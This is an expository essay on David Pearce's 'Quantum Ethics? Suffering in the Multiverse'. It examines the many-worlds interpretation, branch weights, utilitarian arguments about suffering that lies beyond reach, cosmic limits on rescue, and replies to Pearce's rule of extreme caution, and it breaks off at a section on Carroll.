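# David Pearce's "Quantum Ethics? Suffering in the Multiverse" and the ethics of many worlds

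## Pearce's project and the many-worlds interpretation before 2008

"Quantum Ethics? Suffering in the Multiverse" is an essay by the British philosopher David Pearce, who put it online in 2008 and last updated it in 2015. Since the 1990s Pearce has argued, on utilitarian grounds, that humanity should use biotechnology to end the suffering of all sentient creatures. In the essay he considers what that aim amounts to if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and every outcome to which the theory gives any weight happens in some "branch" of the universe. Most physicists do not hold this interpretation.

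### The abolitionist project

Pearce set out his plan to abolish suffering, which he calls the abolitionist project, in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto he published himself through BLTC Research, his network of websites. He describes the plan as "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". Pearce argues that pain and malaise evolved because they helped genes spread in our ancestors' environment, and that a different neural architecture could serve the same functions. Genetic engineering would create this architecture, first in humans and then in other animals. Because the plan covers all sentient life, it includes redesigning the ecosystems in which wild animals starve and eat one another.

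Because pain protects the body, Pearce proposes keeping its warning signal but changing how it feels. In an interview with Clifford Sosis (2022), *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher*, he described the manifesto's core idea as a mind that runs "entirely on gradients of well-being". A person who touched a hot stove would drop from a very good state to a less good one, and would pull the hand away to get back. No experience would fall below hedonic zero, the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Pearce calls redesigning life in this way paradise engineering. He uses the term Darwinian life for life as natural selection has left it, still able to suffer. On his website, in *Paradise-Engineering and the Post-Darwinian Transition*, he predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will have a precise date.

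Pearce takes anaesthesia as a precedent. According to *The End of Suffering* in Philosophy Now, he suggests that the belief that we need emotional pain may come to sound as quaint as the view, printed in a New York medical journal in 1847, that surgery requires pain. The comparison helps answer people who think suffering is indispensable on principle. It is weaker as evidence of feasibility, because an anaesthetist switches off feeling for a few hours in a patient who is lying still, whereas Pearce wants to replace pain as a warning signal in animals that have to look after themselves.

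### Classical and negative utilitarianism

Pearce defends the project on utilitarian grounds. Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's well-being. For classical utilitarians, the best act produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Negative utilitarians, including Pearce, give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, and in strict versions of the view this priority is absolute.

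Suppose a town can hold one of two festivals. The first gives ten people one unit of happiness each and hurts nobody. The second gives the same ten people three units each but causes an eleventh person five units of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores the first at 10 and the second at 30 − 5 = 25, and chooses the second. A strict negative utilitarian considers only the suffering and chooses the first. Milder negative utilitarians give a unit of suffering *k* times the weight of a unit of happiness, with *k* greater than 1. They score the second festival at 30 − 5*k*, so they choose the first if *k* is greater than 4.

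The abolitionist project appeals to both camps because it would remove suffering and add happiness. They disagree about a reality that contains a great deal of each. Both hold that distance makes no moral difference, so an hour of agony in another galaxy counts as much as one next door. The total that matters morally therefore depends on how much sentient life exists, which is partly a question for physics. Quantum mechanics bears on Pearce's ethics for this reason, and he told Sosis that Hugh Everett's interpretation of it "profoundly disturbs me to this day".

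### The Everett interpretation

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each state in which someone might find the system. When several states have nonzero amplitudes, the system is in a superposition of them. According to the Schrödinger equation, which dates from 1926, the wave function changes smoothly and deterministically.

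Textbooks add a second law for measurements. When someone measures the system, the wave function "collapses" at random to a single state, and the probability of each result equals its squared amplitude (the Born rule). The textbooks leave unclear what counts as a measurement and how it could trigger a collapse. In 1957 Everett, an American physicist, proposed dropping the second law. In *One world versus many* (2009), one of the fullest attacks on the many-worlds interpretation, Adrian Kent concedes that whether quantum theory needs two laws is a good question.

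The cosmologist Max Tegmark (2009), in *Many Worlds in Context*, reduces Everett's view to the single postulate that all isolated systems obey the Schrödinger equation. The universe is isolated by definition, so the equation governs a universal wave function that includes observers.

One measurement shows what follows. Take a silver atom whose spin a device can find "up" or "down", and prepare it so that the squared amplitudes are 0.9 and 0.1. Its state is

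√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩

and an observer stands ready to look. If the atom were simply up, a reliable device would leave the observer seeing "up"; if it were simply down, the observer would see "down". Now, the Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each would have become by itself. Atom and observer together must therefore end in the state

√0.9 |up⟩ |observer sees up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩ |observer sees down⟩

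Both terms remain under the equation. There is one wave function throughout, which now has two parts, and the observer has different memories in each. Tegmark stresses that Everett did not postulate a moment at which the world splits.

Decoherence keeps each observer from noticing the other. Parts of a wave function can interfere with each other, as the two paths of an electron do when it passes a pair of slits, and an observer could detect the second part through such interference. But air, light and the atoms of the device itself interact differently with a pointer at "up" than with a pointer at "down", so the surroundings very quickly carry a record of the pointer's position. Once the records differ, interference shrinks to almost nothing. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2011) explains in *Decoherence and Ontology* that one can then predict any later measurement by working out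 what would follow from each alternative alone and averaging the answers, using the squared amplitudes as weights. One would treat a system in a single definite but unknown state the same way. Each part behaves like a roughly classical world with its own history.

Such a part is called a branch, and its squared amplitude is its weight, which Pearce calls "density". Branches do not appear in the basic equations. Wallace argues that this does not make them unreal, since tigers do not appear there either and are still real, as patterns in the underlying matter.

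### Counting branches and weighing them

The measurement of the silver atom has two outcomes and so, on the simplest count, two branches, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The count doesn't depend on the weights. It would still be two if they were 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.999 and 0.001.

The difference becomes clear when the observer measures ten such atoms in a row. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results occur, and a sequence with *r* ups has weight 0.9^*r* × 0.1^(10−*r*).

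| "Up" results out of ten | Number of sequences | Share of all sequences | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.736 |
| 6 to 8 | 375 | 36.6% | 0.262 |
| 5 or fewer | 638 | 62.3% | 0.002 |

Most branches have five or fewer ups, but their total weight is small, and physicists who do experiments of this kind find frequencies that follow the weights. Everett knew that as the number of repetitions grows, the total weight of the branches with untypical frequencies tends to zero, a result Wallace repeated in his earlier survey, *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007). This theorem explains the observed frequencies only if we already accept that low weight means low probability.

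Even the figure of 1,024 was a simplification, since it sorted the branches by the ten results and ignored everything else. Laboratory measurements cause only a little of the branching in the world. Radiation that mutates a cell also causes it, as does any chaotic process, such as the weather, that magnifies tiny differences. These processes run continuously. One can divide the outcome into coarser or finer histories. If one divides too finely, interference between neighbouring histories is no longer negligible, but there is no exact point at which this happens. Wallace concludes that "how many branches are there?" has no answer, much as there is no answer to how many experiences a person had yesterday. It does make sense, however, to say that the branches in which tomorrow is sunny have a combined weight of 0.7.

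Later writers have disagreed about how much this settles. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) presents ratios of weights and ratios of branch numbers as rival candidates for the role of chance, and notes that decoherence leaves the number of branches undefined. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) proposes a new counting method whose ratios agree with the Born rule, but neither work returns to the older picture of one world per outcome.

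People can influence the branches that will grow out of their own, but they cannot act on other branches. A person's actions alter only the part of the wave function that contains that person's body and tools, and because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the other parts evolve as they would have anyway. Contact would require bringing two branches back into interference, which would mean undoing every record held in the air, the light and the surrounding matter. The equation allows this, but for anything the size of a person it is impossible in practice.

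### The objection from probability

The main objection to Everett in 2008 was that probability makes little sense if everything happens. Giving a result a probability of 0.9 normally implies that it may not occur. On Everett's view, both the result and its alternative occur, and an observer who knows the wave function knows this beforehand. *Two dogmas about quantum mechanics* (2007) identifies two things that then need explaining. One is how anyone can be uncertain, or care more about one outcome than another, when all of them occur. The other is what connects a person's expectations to the quantum weights.

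Tegmark answers the first of these with a case that involves no quantum mechanics. Doctors make a perfect copy of a sleeping person, and the two wake in identical rooms, numbered 0 and 1 on the outside of the door. On waking, even someone who knew every detail of the procedure would give even odds on which number was on their door. So a fully predictable process can leave room for uncertainty. The case is less helpful in explaining the weights, because the even odds come from counting two people, and the simplest count also gives two observers for an atom with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Tegmark limits the parallel to branches of equal amplitude. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) includes a sceptical argument that if probability enters the interpretation at all, every branch must get an equal share. Everettians reply that there is no definite number of branches to share it among. This reply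 rules out equal shares, but it does not by itself show that the weights are probabilities.

Kent extends the problem to evidence. He imagines a simulated universe containing a machine with a red button. Each press deletes the universe and starts two successors, identical except that the machine's tape gains a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. The successors have no weights, but the inhabitants believe they do and press the button many times to measure them. Those who see 70% zeros conclude that a zero has weight 0.7, and those who see 20% conclude that it has weight 0.2. Each group then calculates, using its own figure, that branches like its own carry nearly all the weight, and wrongly takes its theory as confirmed. In a variant, the simulators write a number in the sky of each new universe, and the numbers add up to one. Kent calls these weights "decorative" because, although they exist,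 they give nobody a reason to expect or do anything. He thinks Everettians have not shown that quantum weights are any better.

Two more of his cases bear on ethics. In one, the simulators run three copies of the universe with a 0 for every copy with a 1. In the other, they run one of each but make all feelings in the 0 universe three times as intense. Both cases give some reason to treat the 0 outcome as three times as important. After many presses, most inhabitants of the first multiverse will have seen about three-quarters zeros, while most in the second will have seen about half. So a number that correctly measures how much is at stake in a branch can still be a poor guide to what one should expect to see. Whether agents should care about branches in proportion to weight is therefore a separate question from whether experiments support the Born rule.

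Defenders of Everett answer that nobody has a good account of probability in a single world either. In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) argue that Kent's worries also apply to one-world theories. They criticize his proposal to drop probability and treat experimental results as a long string of data that no much shorter description can reproduce. The reply has some force, because the meaning of "probability 0.9" for a single event is a long-standing open problem. But it does not remove a difference that Kent had pointed out. A one-world physicist fits a theory to all the results there are, whereas an Everettian knows that other, equally real observers have results that count against the theory, and needs a reason to discount them.

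### What physicists think now

In 2025 *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and over 1,100 replied. Elizabeth Gibney reported the results in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Of the respondents, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook view, on which a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Another 17% chose "epistemic" views, which treat the wave function as only information. Many worlds came third with 15%, ahead of Bohmian mechanics (7%), in which a wave guides particles along definite paths, and theories of spontaneous collapse (4%). Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct; the rest considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

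*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) found slightly less support for Everett in a second poll the same summer. It collected 1,675 answers through the American Physical Society's magazine. Copenhagen received 35.7% and many worlds 11%, which put many worlds behind both "no opinion" and "other". Because this was an open online survey, its results represent the profession only roughly. Support is higher among specialists who gather to discuss Everett, though still limited. At a conference in September 2007 for the fiftieth anniversary of Everett's paper, Tegmark took what he called a "highly unscientific" poll. Many worlds, grouped with other views that reject collapse, got 19 of 52 votes. When asked whether they felt comfortable calling parallel universes as real as our own, 14 people answered yes and 26 answered no.

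Pearce acknowledges that many physicists reject Everett or suspend judgement, and he attributes this mostly to incredulity. That may be true of some of them, but not of Kent, who grants that the strangeness of many worlds is no compelling argument against them and bases his objection on probability. The guide to five interpretations that *Nature* printed with its survey, in Gibney's *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (2025), includes the same difficulty. Among the drawbacks of many worlds, it lists doubt about whether the view can explain why physicists can predict that some outcomes are more likely than others.

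## The 2008 essay: why most suffering is out of reach

Bryanton's July 2009 blog post *Suffering in the Multiverse* preserves long passages of the essay's early wording. In October 2010 the Brazilian journal Thaumazein printed a full Portuguese translation, *Ética quântica?*, by Gabriel Garmendia da Trindade, then a philosophy student in Santa Maria. The English text now on BLTC's site is the 2015 update.

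Comparing the three versions shows that Pearce made small changes, apparently after the translation, and most of them make the essay more cautious. He originally credited the idea of countless further universes to "contemporary theoretical physics", but now credits it to "some speculative work" in that field. He added a remark about the physicist Lev Vaidman and theories in which causes can run backwards in time. His practical conclusions originally assumed utilitarianism, but he now also offers "the weaker assumption that, other things being equal, suffering is best avoided".

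Pearce gives three reasons why the success of the abolitionist project would be less wonderful than it sounds. Each limits how much suffering the project could end, but none is a reason not to try. Trindade's introduction wrongly presents the essay as a discussion of three arguments against the project.

### The past in a block universe

Pearce begins with the block universe, in which past, present and future events are all equally real. The Darwinian era therefore occupies its stretch of spacetime permanently, and future people can decide when it ends but cannot remove it. Pearce notes that we dread a dentist's appointment and feel joyful relief afterwards, and posthumans may likewise find their ancestors' agony "less real" than their own happy lives. In his view, distance in time doesn't lessen that agony.

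Pearce overstates the case when he writes that general relativity mandates the block universe, though relativity does make the view natural. Suppose two people pass each other in the street, one walking towards the Andromeda galaxy and the other away from it. By the standard definition of simultaneity, they disagree by about a week over what is happening in Andromeda now, and relativity gives no reason to prefer either answer. Anyone who thinks that only the present is real has to say whose present counts. They could, consistently with the equations, define a universal present by the time elapsed since the Big Bang, which cosmologists already use as a convenient clock. Many philosophers dislike this because it adds something that no experiment can detect. Not all physicists accept a timeless picture either. Smolin (2009) argued against it in *The unique universe*.

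The dispute matters less than its place at the start of the essay suggests. The block universe view affects whether past suffering counts toward the total that exists, but nobody can undo past pain on any of these views. Even if only the present exists, it is still true that the pain occurred.

Pearce mentions one complication, the "delayed-choice" experiments, in which a physicist decides how to measure a photon after it has entered the apparatus. The results can look as if the later choice determined the photon's earlier path. Vaidman's approach describes a system between two measurements with two quantum states, one evolving forwards from the earlier measurement and the other backwards from the later one. Neither the experiments nor Vaidman's approach offers a way to change an event that has left a record, and Pearce concludes that even godlike descendants could not erase their origins.

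### The evolutionary bottleneck

In Pearce's argument from many worlds, most branches have physical constants that are wrong for life, and only a small minority of the branches with life produce a species able to redesign its own biology. For example, he writes that suffering "presumably continues indefinitely" in a branch where the meteorite missed Earth and the dinosaurs survived. He argues that only tool-users with language can develop science, and he thinks no reptile could. He allows that ape-like marsupials in Australia might have managed it.

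The claim about constants does not follow from Everett's interpretation. The constants are part of the Schrödinger equation that governs the whole wave function, so by default they are the same in every branch. They vary only if some further theory, such as string theory, makes them quantities that can be in superposition. An explainer in Discover likewise treats quantum branching as one of two separate kinds of multiverse in physics. The error has little effect on the argument, because sterile branches contain no suffering and do not affect comparisons among branches with life.

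It is harder to say what "most" means. Pearce moves between numbers ("googols of branches") and densities, but decoherence leaves the number of branches undefined, so "most" has to be measured by weight. Weighing whole branches is also a problem, because each branch is a history of the whole universe, and one where dinosaurs still rule the Earth may contain engineers in another galaxy. It is better to give each planet with sentient life the weight of its branch, and ask what share of the total weight belongs to planets that produce a species able to abolish suffering. That share is the chance that a planet with sentient life produces such a species, which is a question for biology.

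The best-known argument for a low chance comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, whose reasoning Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reconstruct in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter assumed in 1983 that the Sun would keep the Earth habitable for 10 billion years, and humans appeared about 5 billion years into that period. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, two unrelated processes would take similar amounts of time by coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer. On this view, intelligence never evolves on nearly all planets, and it tends to evolve late on the few where it does.

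The delay would come from a few "hard steps", each unlikely within a star's lifetime. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*^*n*. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. If the model is right, intelligent life should be quite rare, as *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) also infers.

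Mills and his co-authors propose that there may be no hard steps. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live long-term, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Humans would then have appeared late because the Earth could not support them earlier. Steps that seem to have happened once may have happened several times in lineages that died out, or the first success may have prevented later ones. They claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it.

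Most of this debate doesn't affect Pearce's claim. If suffering requires an animal with a nervous system, a planet that never gets beyond microbes adds neither suffering nor rescuers, so only the step from animals to a technological species matters. Suppose this step has a constant chance of happening each year. Animals have been widespread on Earth for about 0.5 billion years, and in models plant life lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion, so the window is about 1.5 to 2.4 billion years. If the average wait is 10 billion years, between 14% and 21% of planets with animals would produce a technological species in that time. For only one in 1,000 to do so, the average wait would have to be roughly 2 trillion years. Nobody knows the true figure, but Pearce's estimate that the share is "extremely small" requires this last step to be very unlikely.

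His remark about reptiles is weak support for one. Crows, which descend from dinosaurs, use tools, and so do octopuses. But crows have no language or science, so this shows only that some of the ingredients evolve outside the mammals. "Indefinitely" is also inaccurate, because without technology, animal life on a planet like ours ends when its star grows too hot or its plants run out of carbon dioxide. Over even longer periods, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* finds eternal sentient life implausible in any universe.

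As a toy example, suppose the bottleneck is one in 1,000 and 99% of the species that can abolish suffering do so. Later suffering then ends in 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 of the life-bearing weight, or about 0.1%, and continues in the other 99.9%. If every able species acted, the share where it ends would rise only from 0.099% to 0.1%. With a bottleneck of one in ten and 99% of able species acting, that share would be 9.9%.

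However, the toy case counts every planet equally, and technological species may spread to other planets. In the toy case, 0.001% of the weight belongs to species that could abolish suffering but don't. If each settled a million planets and brought Darwinian life along, they would account for 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units of suffering, compared with 0.999 for all the planets that never produced such a species. The choices of species able to abolish suffering could then matter more than their rarity.

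### Eternal inflation and the problem of counting

Pearce's third reason concerns suffering beyond the Everett multiverse. He lists several hypotheses that would each add places where beings suffer. Black holes might give birth to new universes, as Smolin has proposed. String theory may allow 10⁵⁰⁰ or more kinds of empty space, each with its own physics. In the very distant future, random fluctuations might assemble conscious brains. The physicist Andrei Linde's hypothesis of eternal inflation has the largest consequence. Rapid expansion stops in some places, which become "pocket universes" like ours, but the space still inflating grows faster than the pockets use it up. If a fixed fraction of pockets contain life, Pearce infers, the amount of suffering "is increasing exponentially".

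This depends on how one counts. Suppose that the number of new universes doubles every billion years, and that each has one billion years of Darwinian life, then nine billion free of suffering, then nothing. Each universe then contains suffering for 10% of its inhabited time. But if we count all the inhabited universes at one moment, about 50% are in their Darwinian stage, because the newest outnumber those a billion years older by two to one, those two billion years older by four to one, and so on. Faster doubling would bring this share close to 100% without changing the history of any individual universe.

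Cosmologists call this the measure problem and have not agreed on a solution. A snapshot requires a common "now" across regions that no signal connects. Relativity does not define one, and different choices of "now" give different proportions. Some proposals count only what a single observer could ever be in causal contact with, which removes the exponential growth. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Pearce's view that all moments are equally real, since the total suffering in reality would then be fixed rather than increasing.

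Pearce's claim that some suffering is beyond help does not depend on eternal inflation or Everett. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that cosmologists generally expect galaxies much like those around us to continue far beyond the region we can see or influence. If some of those galaxies contain animals, those animals are out of our reach in ordinary space.

### What a civilisation could reach

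Within our own branch, Pearce thinks rescue missions are possible in theory across the galaxy and perhaps the "local galactic supercluster", beyond which the accelerating expansion of the universe rules out large-scale engineering. Ord's figures make this more exact. Let *a* be the size of the universe relative to today. Light sent out now covers 1/*a* light years a year, measured by the present distances between galaxies, and in all it covers

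*R* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the infinite future.

If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, this distance would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The actual figure is 16.5 billion, because expansion is proportionally a little faster now than it will be later. Ord calls everything within that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. A slower ship's range is proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed.

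| Average speed | Radius (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 16.5 | 20 billion |
| 10% of it | 1.65 | 20 million |
| 2% of it | 0.33 | about 160,000 |

The bottom row is roughly the scale of our supercluster, so Pearce's guess is reasonable for a civilisation with fairly slow ships. It is too low for one with faster ships, and eventually it will be too high for any civilisation, because about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of range. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), expansion will cut off our Local Group from the rest of the supercluster within about 100 billion years. Ord estimates that the group will be completely isolated in about 150 billion years, with 55 galaxies still in reach.

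Travel time limits rescue more tightly than distance does. Slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, well within the lifetime of a biosphere. But even at the speed of light, reaching half of the affectable galaxies would take 30 billion years. By then, nearly all the animals alive there now and their planets' ecosystems would be gone, so missions on that scale could only help life that arose later.

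Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Evidence that it is weakening has accumulated since 2024, from a map of millions of galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) and from a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars, which Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined several kinds of data and fitted *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. A constant density means *w* = −1 at all times. Their best fit is

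*w* = −0.82 − 0.63 (1 − *a*)

which lies 3.0 standard deviations from a constant, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. Acceleration needs *w* below −1/3, and if one extends the formula into the future, *w* passes that value at *a* ≈ 1.8. Acceleration would then stop before the distances between galaxies had doubled.

That is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the past. Turner (2025), in *ΛCDM*, warns that the formula is not based on a physical theory and that constant dark energy still fits the data well. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" by the DESI result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it.

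If dark energy does fade, the limits change. An ever-expanding universe has a fixed boundary of this kind only while its expansion accelerates. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) also states this condition. Without acceleration, the integral for *R* grows without bound, and a civilisation could eventually reach any galaxy. The universe might also collapse, which would limit time instead of distance. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) found that one model, fitted to the data, gives a 93.8% preference for a future transition that could lead to collapse. For now, Ord's numbers are the best available. Other branches would stay out of reach whatever we learn about dark energy, because distance is not the obstacle.

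### Whether able species would act

Pearce calls it a "controversial assumption" that species able to abolish suffering will almost always do so. He supports it with the history of anaesthesia, which surgeons argued over for a decade or two and then adopted everywhere. He does not find it credible that many branches contain governments that ban painless surgery. He concedes that abolishing mental pain is a less clear-cut case and that fear of opioids still holds back the treatment of physical pain. He believes one can argue that lasting refusal to abolish suffering would be vanishingly rare, but he does not make the argument.

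Anaesthesia spread quickly because surgical patients can usually demand pain relief themselves or have relatives who can. The abolitionist project would mostly benefit wild animals and people not yet born, who can't demand it. A closer precedent is how humans have used anaesthetics on other species, and farmers in many countries still castrate piglets without any. Anaesthesia is also a single case from a single species, so it tells us little about the descendants of alien predators or colonial insects.

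The standard for success is also very high. Pearce asks in what proportion of branches "some or all people" would refuse indefinitely, but whether some would refuse is a different question from whether all would. A society can adopt anaesthesia while a few patients decline it, but suffering has not ended if one community remains capable of suffering and passes that capacity on to its children. It is easy to believe that most people in most branches would accept painless minds, but much harder to believe that nobody would hold out anywhere a civilisation had spread.

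### Bliss against pain

Even if Pearce is right about all of this, and Darwinian life far outweighs the life that replaces it, a classical utilitarian can still deny that reality is bleak. Posthuman happiness may be several orders of magnitude more intense than anything Darwinian minds feel. If so, it should dominate the account, just as a history of life on Earth should focus on humans even though beetles are far more numerous. Pearce raises this objection himself. He answers that negative utilitarians will reject it, and that Darwinian consciousness is not dim for a parent whose child has died, or for anyone with toothache.

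In the toy case, suppose the suffering on each unreformed planet counts as 1 and the happiness on each reformed planet counts as *B*. For a classical utilitarian, the happiness outweighs the suffering if 0.00099*B* is greater than 0.99901, so *B* must exceed about 1,009. If "several orders of magnitude" means four, *B* is 10,000 and the happiness outweighs the suffering by about ten to one. A milder negative utilitarian, who gives suffering *k* times the weight of happiness, needs *B* to exceed about 1,009*k*. For a strict negative utilitarian, no value of *B* is enough.

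Pearce's toothache example therefore does not settle the matter, because a classical utilitarian can grant that pain can be vivid and still maintain that bliss could be more vivid. Pearce also says that the extremes of suffering dwarf the mundane pleasures of Darwinian life. (The 2010 translation accidentally reverses this, making extreme suffering almost nothing beside those pleasures.) Pearce's claim may well be true, but it compares the worst of Darwinian life with its ordinary pleasures, and the reply was about posthuman pleasures. The remaining disagreement is over whether any amount of happiness can make up for agony. *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil* discusses the view of the philosopher of religion Emily Qureshi-Hurst that some evils are so horrendous that no amount of good outbalances them. Anyone who agrees with her will care little how large *B* is.

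### Pearce's advice

The essay ends by urging extreme caution in taking risks and advising people to carry out the abolitionist project here. When that is complete, "if not before", it says they should develop superintelligence to maximise well-being in whatever part of the cosmos it can reach. Once they are absolutely sure that they have done everything possible about suffering elsewhere, "perhaps we should forget about its very existence".

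The weaker premise that Pearce added supports only some of this. If suffering is best avoided, other things being equal, there is a reason to end it wherever doing so sacrifices nothing else of value. But the premise doesn't imply that anyone should maximise well-being across billions of galaxies. That conclusion requires something close to the utilitarianism he assumed in 2008, and a strict negative utilitarian would want the superintelligence to pursue a different goal.

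Forgetting makes sense on utilitarian grounds, because knowing about agony that nobody can relieve causes distress and helps no one. But by Ord's figures, a civilisation that waited to forget until it had done everything it could would still be travelling long after the Sun had burned out. It would also have to be certain of its physics. Pearce allows that modern physics may be wrong that other branches are out of reach, and people who had forgotten those branches would have no reason to look for the mistake.

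## The rule of extreme caution and the replies to it, 2008 to 2019

Pearce also applies his argument about many worlds to daily life. He says that if Everett is right, people should change what they regard as an acceptable risk. His argument for this takes up one paragraph of the text on BLTC's site and runs as follows.

1. People treat very small risks as if they were zero, because natural selection fitted their intuitions to a classical world.
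2. If Everett is right, everything physically possible happens in some branch, so a harm that seemed merely unlikely is certain to occur somewhere, at low density.
3. One should aim to minimise the number of branches in which one injures anyone.
4. Therefore one should take far fewer risks than people do now and should drive, for example, "ultracautiously".

Pearce does not think anyone can reduce the number to zero. He writes that quantum mechanics would be false if a motorist left no "trail of mayhem". He also notes that people are inconsistent about long odds, since they buy lottery tickets hoping for a freakish win but disregard equally freakish harms.

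He wants the whole world to reassess risk this way, supported by institutions and research, because he thinks the stakes are too high to leave to private initiative. Quantum supercomputers might eventually do the "felicific calculus" (Jeremy Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains) across branches, if enhanced human brains cannot manage it. But a quantum computer could only calculate what probably happens in other branches, not observe them. Road-safety agencies already do a simple version of that calculation when they multiply casualties by probabilities.

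The third premise refers to the number of branches, which is undefined, although the second refers to their density. Even if someone fixed a way of counting, the rule would have absurd results. Suppose a radiation monitor is clicking in a crash victim's emergency room. Each random click multiplies the branches that contain her injury, so by a count of branches the monitor could do more harm than the car. The third premise makes more sense as advice to minimise the combined weight of the branches in which one injures someone. Pearce needs weight in any case, because even a slow driver hits somebody in some branches, and slowing down only reduces the weight of those branches.

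### One drive in one world and in many

Suppose that a drive has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a pedestrian, that the injury would cause a million units of suffering, and that driving more slowly halves the chance. In a single world, the expected suffering is

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 at normal speed, and 0.0000005 × 1,000,000 = 0.5 at the lower speed.

On Everett's view, the branches with the injury have a combined weight of 0.000001 and each contains a million units, so the weighted sum is again 1, or 0.5 for the slower drive. Slowing down therefore lowers the sum by 0.5, and if the delay does less harm than that, the driver should slow down whether or not Everett is right.

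The one-in-a-million chance of a crash partly reflects ignorance about the driver's own branch. A crash may follow in most of her future branches if a brake hose has already cracked, but in very few if the brakes are sound. The sum does not distinguish this ignorance from the uncertainty that comes from future branching.

If there is only one world, the drive will almost certainly hurt nobody, but if there are many, it is certain to hurt somebody in at least one of them, at any speed. A driver who cared only about whether an injury happens anywhere would therefore have no reason to slow down.

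Now suppose the car is taking a patient to hospital, and the slower drive adds a one in 100,000 chance that the patient will suffer as badly as the injured pedestrian would.

| | Expected suffering of pedestrian | Extra expected suffering of patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slower | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Slow driving is now about ten times worse. It would be the better choice only if it added less than one in two million to the patient's risk. Under Premise 3, the driver should still go slowly, because the illness, rather than the driver, causes any harm that results from arriving late.

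### Vinding's objections

Magnus Vinding's 2018 blog post, *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, made the general point behind the hospital case. Someone who wants to reduce suffering should minimise expected suffering rather than the number of branches in which they injure someone. Extremely cautious people get less done, and so fail to prevent suffering that they could have prevented. Vinding allows that people should perhaps be much more careful than they are, but he denies that many worlds are the reason.

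Vinding also argues that we should act the same way whether there is one world or many, since a small chance of something terrible is equally worth avoiding in either case. We reached the same result in the driving example, but we did so by multiplying the pedestrian's suffering by the weight of her branch. Vinding mentions in passing that expected outcomes might differ in a quantum multiverse. He doesn't argue that suffering should count in proportion to branch weight, and if it shouldn't, Pearce's conclusion could still hold.

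His next objection is that a very large universe would already imply whatever many worlds imply. If space extends far enough, drivers exactly like this one are setting off on identical roads, and about one in a million of them will hit someone. People who believe this and drive normally have no obvious reason to change when they hear about Everett. Pearce could reply that they should have been driving ultracautiously all along. The two cases also differ for anyone who thinks it matters who causes a harm. Other drivers hit the distant pedestrians, whereas on Everett's view every injured version of the pedestrian is a victim of this drive.

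Finally, Vinding appeals to Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), which considers people who may be one of several identical copies and cannot tell which. Armstrong sets aside the probability of being each copy. Identical copies will decide alike, so each should follow the policy that would be best if all of them followed it. With *N* identical drivers, slowing down prevents 0.5*N* units of suffering and causes *N* delays. *N* cancels out, so the choice is the same as for one driver.

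Vinding concludes that altruists should act the same way however many copies of them exist. That is true of the drive but too strong as a summary of Armstrong. In his main example, a fair coin determines whether one copy wakes (heads) or two (tails), and each copy that wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of *x* pounds, an altruist who adds up everyone's gains expects

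½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

and should pay up to 67p. One who averages over the copies expects ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and should stop at 50p. The number of copies can therefore matter when it depends on the outcome. Armstrong's theory supports Vinding only if branching doesn't change how much there is to add up. If one measures by weight, it doesn't, because the weights of new branches add up to the weight of the branch they came from.

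### Carroll on conduct

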